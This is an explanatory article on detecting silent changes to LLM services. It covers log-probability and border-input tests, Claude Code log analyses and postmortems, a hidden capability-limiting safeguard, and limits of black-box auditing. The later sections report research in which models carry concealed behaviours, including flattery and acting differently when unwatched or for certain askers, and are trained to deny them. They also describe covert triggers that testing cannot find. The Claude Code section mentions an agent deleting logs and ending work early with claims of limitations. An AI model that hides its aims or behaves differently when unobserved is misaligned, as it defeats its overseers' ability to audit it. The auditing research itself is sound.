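A single letter is enough because retraining or quantising a model normally changes all its weights, and so shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. In experiments on altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of retraining on one example. It gave altered copies a higher score than unaltered ones 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. (Guessing would give 50%.)

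The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter returned them, and a provider can withdraw them at any time. For services that don't return them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are short prompts where two next tokens are almost tied for most likely.

At temperature zero, a small change to the weights doesn't change the answer if one token is much more likely than the rest. If two tokens are tied for most likely, rounding determines which one is returned, and repeated requests return a mixture of both. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the two stops appearing.

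To find border inputs, the tester sends a thousand or more very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial services. They then sent five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference, and sent the same five three times each for every later check.

Three repeats of one prompt aren't enough to show that a model has changed. If two tokens are still equally likely, the chance that all three answers are the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so a tester who reported a change whenever a token went missing would often be wrong. With ten repeats, the chance falls to 0.2%. The researchers instead measured how far the token proportions had moved and averaged this over the five prompts. In live monitoring, they reported a change only if the average stayed below a threshold for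 at least four days and then above it for at least another four days.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the same prompts for every service. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. Software turns the first token of each answer into a list of numbers and compares fingerprints using energy distance, a statistic like MMD but based on distances instead of similarities. A sequential test, as in the analysis of complaints, combines the evidence from successive fingerprints. In trials with deliberate changes, nearly every change triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint, with no false positives. The exception, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

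### The four main methods compared

| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | API text at a fixed temperature | API text and an authentic copy of the model | API that returns log-probabilities | API that allows temperature zero |
| Works on closed models | Yes, against an earlier sample | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requests per check | About 250 | 100, plus 10,000 answers from the copy | About 10 | 15, after a search that often takes over 1,000 |
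| Cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 a year | Not reported | $0.14 a year | $2.20 a year |
| Smallest changes detected | 42 steps of retraining, more often than not | Retraining on 500 examples | One step of retraining | One step of retraining |
| Error rates in experiments | 5% false positives, about 23% of altered copies missed | 5% false positives, most 8-bit copies missed | Altered copy scores higher 91.5% of the time | Altered copy scores higher 90% of the time |
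| Found in live services | 11 of 31 differed from Meta's weights | 2 of 4 differed from an authentic copy | 37 suspected changes on 189 services in over four months | 8 of 53 services changed in 23 days |

The costs aren't quite comparable. The cost for border inputs covers a complete check every hour, while the cost for Model Equality Testing and log-probability tracking covers one answer per prompt each hour, so a complete check takes several hours. The error rates also come from different experiments.

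Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the changes suspected on live services were real. For log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues reported only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average, which chance is unlikely to explain. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models. The researchers found none on 19 OpenAI services.

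One of the eight changes that border inputs revealed has a public explanation. In January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company had announced this in its changelog, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed the change.

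### Why a change need not be a decline

More sensitive tests also pick up more harmless changes. In December 2025 the monitoring system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at Parasail, which hosts open models. The company confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Batching requests together can have a similar effect, so answers may shift slightly between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. A tester should therefore collect both samples at the same times of day.

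Formatting can also distort test results. Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the characters no longer lined up. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

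The size of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the gap in their scores on a programming test, and found that MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in those gaps. Some pairs gave very different answers but scored almost equally, often because both did badly in different ways.

A change can be serious even if nobody intended it. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company found them, and that at the peak the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A user can run a two-sample test to learn when to look for such a fault, but still needs tasks with checkable answers to find out whether the model's answers have become worse.

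Marking a model's answers continuously is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. It makes more sense to run a cheap test continuously and mark answers only when that test suggests the model has changed.

### What a chat user can run

None of the four methods works as designed in a chat window. ChatGPT and Claude don't let chat users set the temperature or see log-probabilities, and ordinary users have no authentic copy of the model to compare with. Model Equality Testing comes closest, because a user could save 250 answers today and compare them with 250 more next month. At a minute per answer, each set would take about four hours to collect.

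The result would also be hard to interpret, because the difference could come from memory, routing or a new system prompt. Mei and colleagues tested a service that openly adds its own system prompt to an ordinary open model. Their method flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. Someone using an API can avoid most of these complications and run border inputs for a few dollars a year, but that tests only the API.

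Obscure factual questions are a more promising basis for a chat test. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether resellers supply the models they advertise. All models give the same answers to easy questions, and a model's answers to very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one that other models don't share. The researchers collect about 100 to 700 such questions per model, all with numerical answers, and count how many of the reseller's answers differ from the official API's.

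In experiments, the test detected all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials with different role instructions, temperatures and added documents, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. The test flagged seven of 28 services from six resellers for giving answers inconsistent with the official model, and six of those seven were supposed to be Claude.

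The researchers used APIs, but a chat user could adapt the method by comparing a chatbot's answers with its earlier ones. The questions might ask for the lengths of little-known bridges or the opening years of small railway stations. With memory and web search off, the user asks each question in three separate chats and keeps 100 questions that get the same answer every time, right or wrong. The next day, they ask all 100 again, ten to a message, to see how many answers change even though the model is presumably the same.

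Suppose four of the 100 answers change in the second round. Because the true rate of change could be higher than 4%, Fang and colleagues use an upper confidence limit, here about 11%. The user would then need at least 18 different answers in a later round to conclude, at the 5% level, that the model has changed. For the four models where the researchers reported this comparison, another model answered 21% to 56% of the questions differently. At 21%, 100 questions would reveal a complete swap about three times in four, and at 56% almost always.

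The answers that differ should be spread over several messages, since a single message sent to another model could produce ten of them. This test would also miss a change that did not affect the model's factual memory, such as a new rule about medical questions. A user who cares about a particular kind of task should save some examples and repeat those as well, or look for a baseline in their work records.

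## Using your own records to show that a model changed

Programmers who use an AI agent often have a baseline for comparison without planning one, because the agent's software logs what it does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves each session as a file on the user's computer. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, used thousands of these files to argue that Claude had got worse. Three weeks later Anthropic confirmed faults in Claude Code, but most of the decline in her data came before any of them.

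### Laurenzo's measurements

Laurenzo filed her complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running many Claude Code agents at once to write compilers and graphics drivers. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the full analysis posted on Vanik's account, covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a search). Claude Opus 4.6, the model suspected of having changed, did the counting and wrote the text.

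One measure was how many files the model read per edit. A model that changes code without reading what surrounds it is more likely to break something. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These measures are good for detecting a change because software can count them the same way every week, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was lazy.

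Another measure was the length of the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In early March, Claude Code began leaving this text out of the logs. It was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March and from all of them by 12 March, but each block still had a coded signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the signature closely tracked the length of the text (correlation 0.971), so the analysis used the signatures to estimate how long the hidden thinking was. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. It was 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

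Laurenzo concluded that the hiding of the model's thinking "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality. Users had reported the decline on 8 March, the day the hidden share of the thinking passed half. She believed the model had been thinking less since February and that the hiding kept users from seeing this.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April and also posted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He attributed the fall in thinking to two other changes. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. On 3 March, it had lowered the default "effort" setting to medium and notified users in a dialog box. Users could change the setting back.

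Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), a postmortem published on 23 April, gave three causes. The first was the lower default effort, which the postmortem dates to 4 March. Anthropic had reversed it on 7 April and now called it "the wrong tradeoff". The second was a caching bug that lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old thinking once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared it again at every turn, so the model kept working without the record of why it had chosen its approach. The third was a line in the system prompt from 16 to 20 April that told the model to keep its text short, with final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. One of Anthropic's evaluations later showed that this line lowered performance by 3%.

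The table sets these dates beside Laurenzo's weekly figures.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (data from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium; hiding begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Hiding complete |
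| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug begins |
| 30 March (data to 1 April) | 1.6 | |

### Which causes fit the dates

This data ends two weeks before the brevity instruction was added, so the instruction can't have affected it. The caching bug could have affected only the last seven days, and perhaps not even those, because Anthropic found that a separate change to the display of thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Of the three causes in the postmortem, only the lower effort can explain the figure of 2.0 for 8 to 23 March. The dates of the other two don't support the conclusion in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with all three causes.

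The postmortem also doesn't explain the drop in February. Claude was down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before the effort change. That is roughly four fifths of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0. Adaptive thinking fits the date best, but the postmortem doesn't mention it. Opus 4.6 was also a new model, and may read fewer files than its predecessor. If Laurenzo and Vanik started using Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking at about the same time, the logs can't separate their effects. The lower effort setting, Cherny's other explanation for the shorter thinking in late February, came too late to have caused it.

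Laurenzo's own estimates count against her diagnosis. If Anthropic had cut the model's thinking as it hid it, the median should have fallen in March, but it went from 560 characters to 600. The hiding also began a day or two after the effort change, so any harm from lower effort would have looked in the logs like harm from the hiding. (The estimates do assume that signatures kept the same relationship to length once the text was gone, which no outsider could check.)

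Cherny's first reply was also incomplete. A Hacker News user sent him records of five conversations, all at high effort. Cherny found that the turns in which Claude had made things up, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, and he suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little. Laurenzo's median probably wouldn't show this fault, because a turn with no thinking leaves no block to measure. The user then switched adaptive thinking off and still got poor answers. Someone else reported a huge improvement from doing the same, but neither described a controlled comparison.

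Others disputed that effort was the problem. Laurenzo wrote that no combination of effort settings had fixed the behaviour in her group's tests. Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, called the tool "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort. If they were right, the lower default effort setting can't fully explain even the March figures.

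Anthropic announced the effort change in a dialog box and, according to a spokesperson, in the changelog, but many people missed it. One Hacker News user lost about a day's work before finding out. For anyone who suspects a change, reading the changelog is a quicker first step than analysing months of logs.

### Other explanations for the difference

The fall is unlikely to be luck. The three highest of the ten weekly figures came in the first three weeks, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the order were random. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the same project often runs from one week into the next, so neighbouring weeks aren't independent. Other causes are harder to rule out than luck, because the model wasn't the only thing that changed.

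In February the two programmers ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March they ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. New projects may need more writing and less reading. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, partly to do research. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the main agent's log may show the edit but not the reading. These changes could explain some of the fall in March. They can't easily explain the low figures in mid-February, when the programmers say they were still running at most three sessions at a time. But the analysis gives no weekly counts of edits, so those figures may come from only a few sessions.

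The analysis reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February and attributes much of the increase to a worse model repeating failed work. But the February count is probably incomplete, which would make the increase look too large. The analysis's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone, or about ten for every request it counts in January and February together. A model can make several tool calls in one request, but an average of ten is hard to believe.

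The baseline contains little data because Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, which held most of his work. He remembered January as a good month, but only summary figures survive. The "good" period is therefore two weeks with about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March. Reads per edit also varied a lot within the baseline, so the measured fall is 91% from the last days of January but 62% from the week of 9 February.

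Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work when its message contained one of more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue?" or "known limitation". The script caught 173 messages in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. This is the most dramatic figure in the analysis, but also the weakest. The earlier zero means very little because Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in a particular failure, and the script apparently didn't exist in February. Some of the messages may also have been correct, since code can contain an "existing bug".

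A fairer test would run the finished list over the February transcripts as well. Even that would favour February, because the phrases came from failures in March. A better test would have someone choose the phrases from a mix of transcripts from both months, without seeing the dates. Someone should also check the counts by hand, because the script's catches add up to 149 by category and 176 by day, and neither matches the total of 173.

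With more than 200,000 tool calls, almost any difference will look statistically significant. But the thousands of calls within a project share the same code, instructions and user, so they are not independent. Anyone analysing their own logs should compare weeks or sessions within one project and keep the number of agents the same.

### How long confirmation took

Laurenzo's group and the other complainants were right that Claude Code had become worse. Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models, not the models themselves. Anthropic publicly explained the problems 50 days after the effort change and three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint. The company had begun investigating in early March, but its staff often used different versions of the program than the public did, and its tests didn't reproduce the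 faults at first.

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it far more common. About 30% of people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so one user could get bad responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. From late August, two other bugs disrupted how the software chose words.

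So the fact that users' reports conflicted was no reason to dismiss them. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. By 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 fault began, Anthropic had confirmed it on its status page, as Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025). Some users had accused Anthropic of making the model worse to save money. Anthropic denied this, and users' records couldn't show who was right.

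One of the word-choice bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A user could search months of their saved conversations for such characters in a few minutes. Finding none in the earlier months would be evidence that the model had changed, because the same search covers every month.

OpenAI was much quicker to confirm that it was routing emotional conversations to a different model. On 27 September 2025, a user on X published evidence that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the routing system the next day. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a user's study of 48 exchanges, gives this timeline. The evidence was a label in the technical data sent with each answer, so nobody had to infer the switch from the style of the replies. OpenAI had also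 built the router and already knew about it, whereas Anthropic had to find its bugs before it could confirm them.

The label showed which model had answered, but not what had triggered the switch. OpenAI had written on 2 September about routing people in "acute distress". Lex, who called the chatbot "Nexus", found that "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. This supports the complaint that the router affected people who weren't in distress, and Turley's own description, "sensitive and emotional topics", was also broader than "acute distress". But the two messages differ in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in a conversation. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message triggers the router, but the study looked in detail only at messages that ChatGPT had rerouted,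 so it can't show how many similar messages weren't rerouted.

### Setting up a baseline in advance

A better record starts before anyone suspects a change. A programmer could pick 12 small jobs from past work, each with automatic tests that check the result, and save a copy of the code as it stood before each job. Once a month, they would have Claude Code do each job three times, with the same instructions and starting code, in a new session each time. If the model normally passes 80% of the 36 runs, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%.

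Users should write down their main measure before the first run, such as the number of runs that pass all the tests. A second measure, such as reads per edit, can help explain a drop. They also need a rule for how large a drop raises an alarm. With 29 passes in the first month, 20 or fewer in a later month would be a significant fall at the 5% level. Monthly checks will eventually produce a false positive, so after an alarm users should do a second batch of runs before complaining publicly.

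Pinning the settings means choosing the model and the effort level explicitly instead of accepting the defaults. But a test with everything pinned would have missed some of the faults of spring 2026:

| Fault | Runs that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Runs on default settings, but not runs fixed at high effort |
| Caching bug | Only a job that the tester leaves for over an hour and then resumes |
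| Brevity instruction | Runs on the newest version of the program, but not on a saved older one |

It's therefore worth running some jobs with fixed settings and others with the defaults, and including one with a long break. Keeping an old version of the program also helps to locate a change. If only the new version does worse, the cause is probably in the program, but if both do worse, it is more likely on Anthropic's servers. Even so, nobody working alone would have caught the brevity instruction from its effect on quality. If it lowered the pass rate from 60% to 57%, a reliable test would need about 4,200 runs of each version.

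Some people publish results from larger tests. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project, created in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, that runs Claude Code every day on a fixed selection of programming tasks. It always uses the newest version of the program and the best current model, so the results track what users get but can't show whether a change came from a new model or a fault. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown plots each day's result with a 90% confidence interval, which helps readers judge whether a change could be due to chance. With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate of 60%, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, so one bad day doesn't prove that the model changed. Pooling a week's results would narrow it to about 4 points either way.

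For each run, the tester should save the full transcript, the date, the model name, the version of the program and the settings, and keep copies where the agent can't delete them. Someone who uses only a chat product can keep similar records by repeating a dozen tasks each month that have checkable answers, such as adding up the figures in a saved invoice or finding a clause in an old contract. They should choose the model by name, use temporary chats without personalisation, and save the provider's release notes with each month's answers.

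## What questioning alone cannot establish

The Claude Code faults showed up in saved records because people had used the same tool on the same kind of work for months. But a provider can also weaken a few answers on one subject from the day it releases a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Users then have no earlier records to compare with.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. One paragraph described a safeguard against requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user wouldn't know. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) copied, Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal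 calculations as it ran, or apply a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Press accounts differ about what the safeguard covered. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes its targets as researchers using Fable 5 to create competing models, which could include distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Engadget also reports that Fable 5 quietly passed such requests to a lesser model. However, the original card lists distillation among the subjects where Anthropic's interventions were visible, and states that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model under the hidden safeguard. thezvi quotes the same passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The hidden safeguard therefore covered only frontier model development. Anthropic's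 *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, puts both distillation and frontier model development under the same visible fallback.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours of the release and centred on that one paragraph. People apparently learned about the safeguard by reading about it, not by noticing weak answers. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user every time.

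Anthropic explained its original choice to make the safeguard invisible in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard, presumably by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. It therefore has to be robust, which takes time and tends to require blocking more harmless requests around the forbidden subject. An invisible safeguard doesn't show users when it has been triggered, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

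Fable 5's biology safeguard, which was always visible, gives some support to this argument. It was so broad at launch that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the update also shows that a provider can narrow a safeguard without hiding it, though the work took two months. Hiding a safeguard also denies feedback to customers whose harmless requests trigger it, as well as to people trying to evade it, so those customers can't report the mistake.

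### How many requests it takes to meet a rare event

Suppose the safeguard had affected requests at random, so that each had a 0.03% chance of getting a weakened answer. The probability of meeting at least one in n requests is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ, which reaches 95% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

Someone who sends 20 requests a day would need 16 months. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general formula. If a share ε of requests triggers some behaviour, and the tester accepts a probability η of missing it, the tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε requests.

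A user can receive a weakened answer without recognising it. Suppose Fable 5 normally solved 80% of a user's tasks and failed every task that the safeguard affected. The overall success rate would fall from 80% to 79.976%. By the formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need about 44 million requests with the safeguard and as many without it to detect this drop reliably.

The affected requests were about one subject, so a person who asked Fable 5 for recipes, legal advice and ordinary programming help could have sent a million requests without triggering the safeguard. But if the organisations it was aimed at were 0.1% of all organisations and sent an average number of requests, it would have affected about 30% of those requests, and nine requests would have given them a 95% chance of at least one weakened answer.

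Those organisations had no version of the model without the safeguard to compare against. Testing from a colleague's account would not have helped, because the safeguard depended on the subject, not on who was asking. Changing the subject would have removed the safeguard but also changed the difficulty of the task. The best available test was probably to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 was far ahead on ordinary programming but no better on training systems, that would have been a reason for suspicion. But new models don't improve equally at everything, so the gap could also have arisen without a safeguard.

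A tester can do better than random sampling by following up odd answers, and real safeguards are usually triggered by subjects that a tester can guess. But Srivastava proves that choosing questions carefully doesn't help in the worst case, where a random-looking formula scatters a model's triggers among all possible inputs. Whatever the tester has learned so far, the next question has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, so the chance of finding any in m questions is at most m × ε. If ε is 0.03%, a thousand carefully chosen questions have at most a 30% chance of finding a trigger.

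A second proof covers a trigger that works like a password and can be produced only by someone with a secret key. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no feasible amount of testing would find it. A provider could attach such a password to selected customers' requests, and everyone who tested the model without it would see normal answers. Both proofs limit what a clean test result can guarantee, but neither is evidence that any provider uses triggers this way.

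### The bouncer problem

Users could also ask for the reason behind each decision, but *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that they can't tell whether a single explanation is true by checking whether it makes sense. The paper compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes.

Their provider makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, using some features it is allowed to consider and some it isn't. It then takes three steps:

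1. It makes the decision using everything, including the forbidden features.
2. It finds an innocent rule, one that uses only permitted features, that gives the same decision for this particular person.
3. It announces the decision and gives the innocent rule as the explanation.

The second step is always possible. At worst, the provider can use a rule that refuses people with exactly this applicant's permitted features and accepts everyone else. That rule would look odd, but exactly half of all possible innocent rules give the right decision for this person, because every rule that gives the wrong one has an opposite that gives the right one.

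Suppose a lender requires £10,000 in savings from people over 60 and £5,000 from everyone else. It tells a 62-year-old with £8,000 that her savings are below the £10,000 minimum, and a 49-year-old with £8,000 that his are above the £5,000 minimum. Each explanation fits its decision, but neither mentions age. Le Merrer and Trédan's program works in essentially this way. It takes a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions), removes each question about a forbidden feature, and keeps only the branch that applies to the person asking.

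The two applicants can detect the lie only by comparing their results, which show that one was refused and the other accepted, something no single rule that ignores age could do. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They prove that an incoherent pair exists if and only if forbidden features affect the decisions. Finding one therefore proves that the model uses forbidden features, but a tester who finds none can't rule this out without trying every possible input.

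To see how hard the search is in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 bank customers with 24 features each. They took 50 customers and replaced each one's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, then counted how often the network's decision changed. The last column below is calculated from their rates with the formula used for the Fable 5 safeguard.

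| Features replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Whether a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

(Le Merrer and Trédan print higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555. These correspond to a 99.9% chance, and the ones for age and employment have changed places.)

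These figures are rough, because the altered profiles all come from the same 50 people and the rates varied a lot from one network to another. But a bank would surely notice one person sending it hundreds of loan applications, and Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a provider can limit the number of queries.

People can share the work by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) finds that even this may take an exorbitant number of queries when the system uses many features. The number depends largely on how widely each explanation applies. Many people can check the lender's explanation against their own case if it covers everyone with less than £10,000, but hardly anyone can if it covers only people almost identical to the applicant.

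One contradictory pair of answers from a chatbot isn't proof, because the answers are randomly sampled, so the tester has to compare refusal rates, as in Fatima Hassan's paired test. A chatbot's stated reasons for refusing are also weaker evidence than the reasons in this theory, because they don't have to fit the decision.

### Different causes, identical answers

Even a good paired test can't show which part of the provider's system caused a bias. Camargo proves this for a hidden adjustment to the sampling.

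Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives token w probability P(w), and the provider wants it to have probability Q(w). Before each draw, software adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the token's score. Converting the scores back into probabilities then multiplies P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), giving exactly Q(w). In the earlier example of the two laptop makers, adding log(1.2) to one score and log(0.8) to the other turns an even split into 60–40.

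A second model that splits its answers 60–40 by itself would have the same answer probabilities as the first system, so users could not tell which of the two they were using, however many answers they collected.

The proof assumes that the original model gives some probability to every token the desired probabilities include, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero. It also assumes that the provider can calculate the right adjustment at every point in every conversation, and that the second model exists. Real systems will rarely match this exactly. For example, a crude adjustment might favour the maker's name even when the question is about the maker's bankruptcy, which would be a clue to the adjustment.

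Camargo's result also assumes that the tester has only the model's answers. In practice people have other evidence, such as an extracted instruction that mentions the laptop maker, or a bias that began on the day the provider announced a partnership. Such evidence can make one cause far more likely than another. Camargo's result means that the case for a particular cause has to rest on it, since repeating the question can't supply it.

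If an API returns log-probabilities, a tester could read the 60–40 split from a single request instead of estimating it from about 200 answers. They would help identify the cause only if the provider records them before the adjustment, since values recorded afterward would be the same for both systems. The earlier values would show 50–50 while the answers kept coming out 60–40, which would reveal the adjustment.

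A tester can learn more by running a reference copy of the model on their own computer. If the copy splits 50–50 and the service splits 60–40, something differs between them, though not necessarily the sampling. The tester can then add suspected causes, such as a system prompt, to the copy one at a time and see which reproduces the service's answers. If the copy also splits 60–40 with nothing added, the weights alone are enough to explain the bias. Nobody outside the provider can run these tests on a closed model.

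### Asking models that have something to hide

Another approach is to ask the model directly whether it has a hidden aim. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models for which they knew the true answer. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, producing 56 models.

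The researchers measured confessions with 50 prompts designed to draw one out, sometimes supplying the first words of the reply. Before the training against confession, all the models taught from documents confessed often, but most of those taught from conversations didn't confess reliably. After that training, confessions were rare, especially with the method that penalised confessing directly. A model's denial is therefore very weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour.

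The researchers then had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model 16 times. In the basic version, it could only hold conversations and add text to the system prompt. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Other versions had an extra tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
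| Plus adjusting the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Plus many replies whose first words it supplied | 51.6% |
| Plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Plus many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Conversation worked well for behaviours that appear in ordinary answers. The basic investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, because the concern affected the models' answers even though they wouldn't disclose it. Asking a model for advice and examining its answer is clearly better than asking it to disclose the behaviour.

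Questioning worked badly for behaviours that depend on who is asking. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and the basic investigator rarely found this. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic, and the investigator then tried saying the same. An ordinary user would have to think of making that claim unprompted. The three most successful tools also need access that a chat window doesn't provide.

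Better access to a model doesn't guarantee that an investigation will succeed either. On the models that were hardest to investigate, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped investigations of some models and hindered others. The honesty adjustment did the most harm, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have and sent the investigator after false leads. Neither an admission nor a denial is therefore proof of whether a model has a fault.

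These rates don't carry over directly to commercial chatbots. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was not the strongest model available, so a better one might find more. But ten guesses is generous, and behaviours that researchers plant with brief training may be easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training.

A tester who can retrain the model has another option. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a habit faster if it already has it. They built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody was checking the answers, and five matching models that always behaved. Ten methods of tricking the models into revealing the bad behaviour failed to distinguish the two groups. The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples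 of that behaviour, allowing only 5% of its weights to change. The models with the hidden habit picked it up more strongly in every case. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one.

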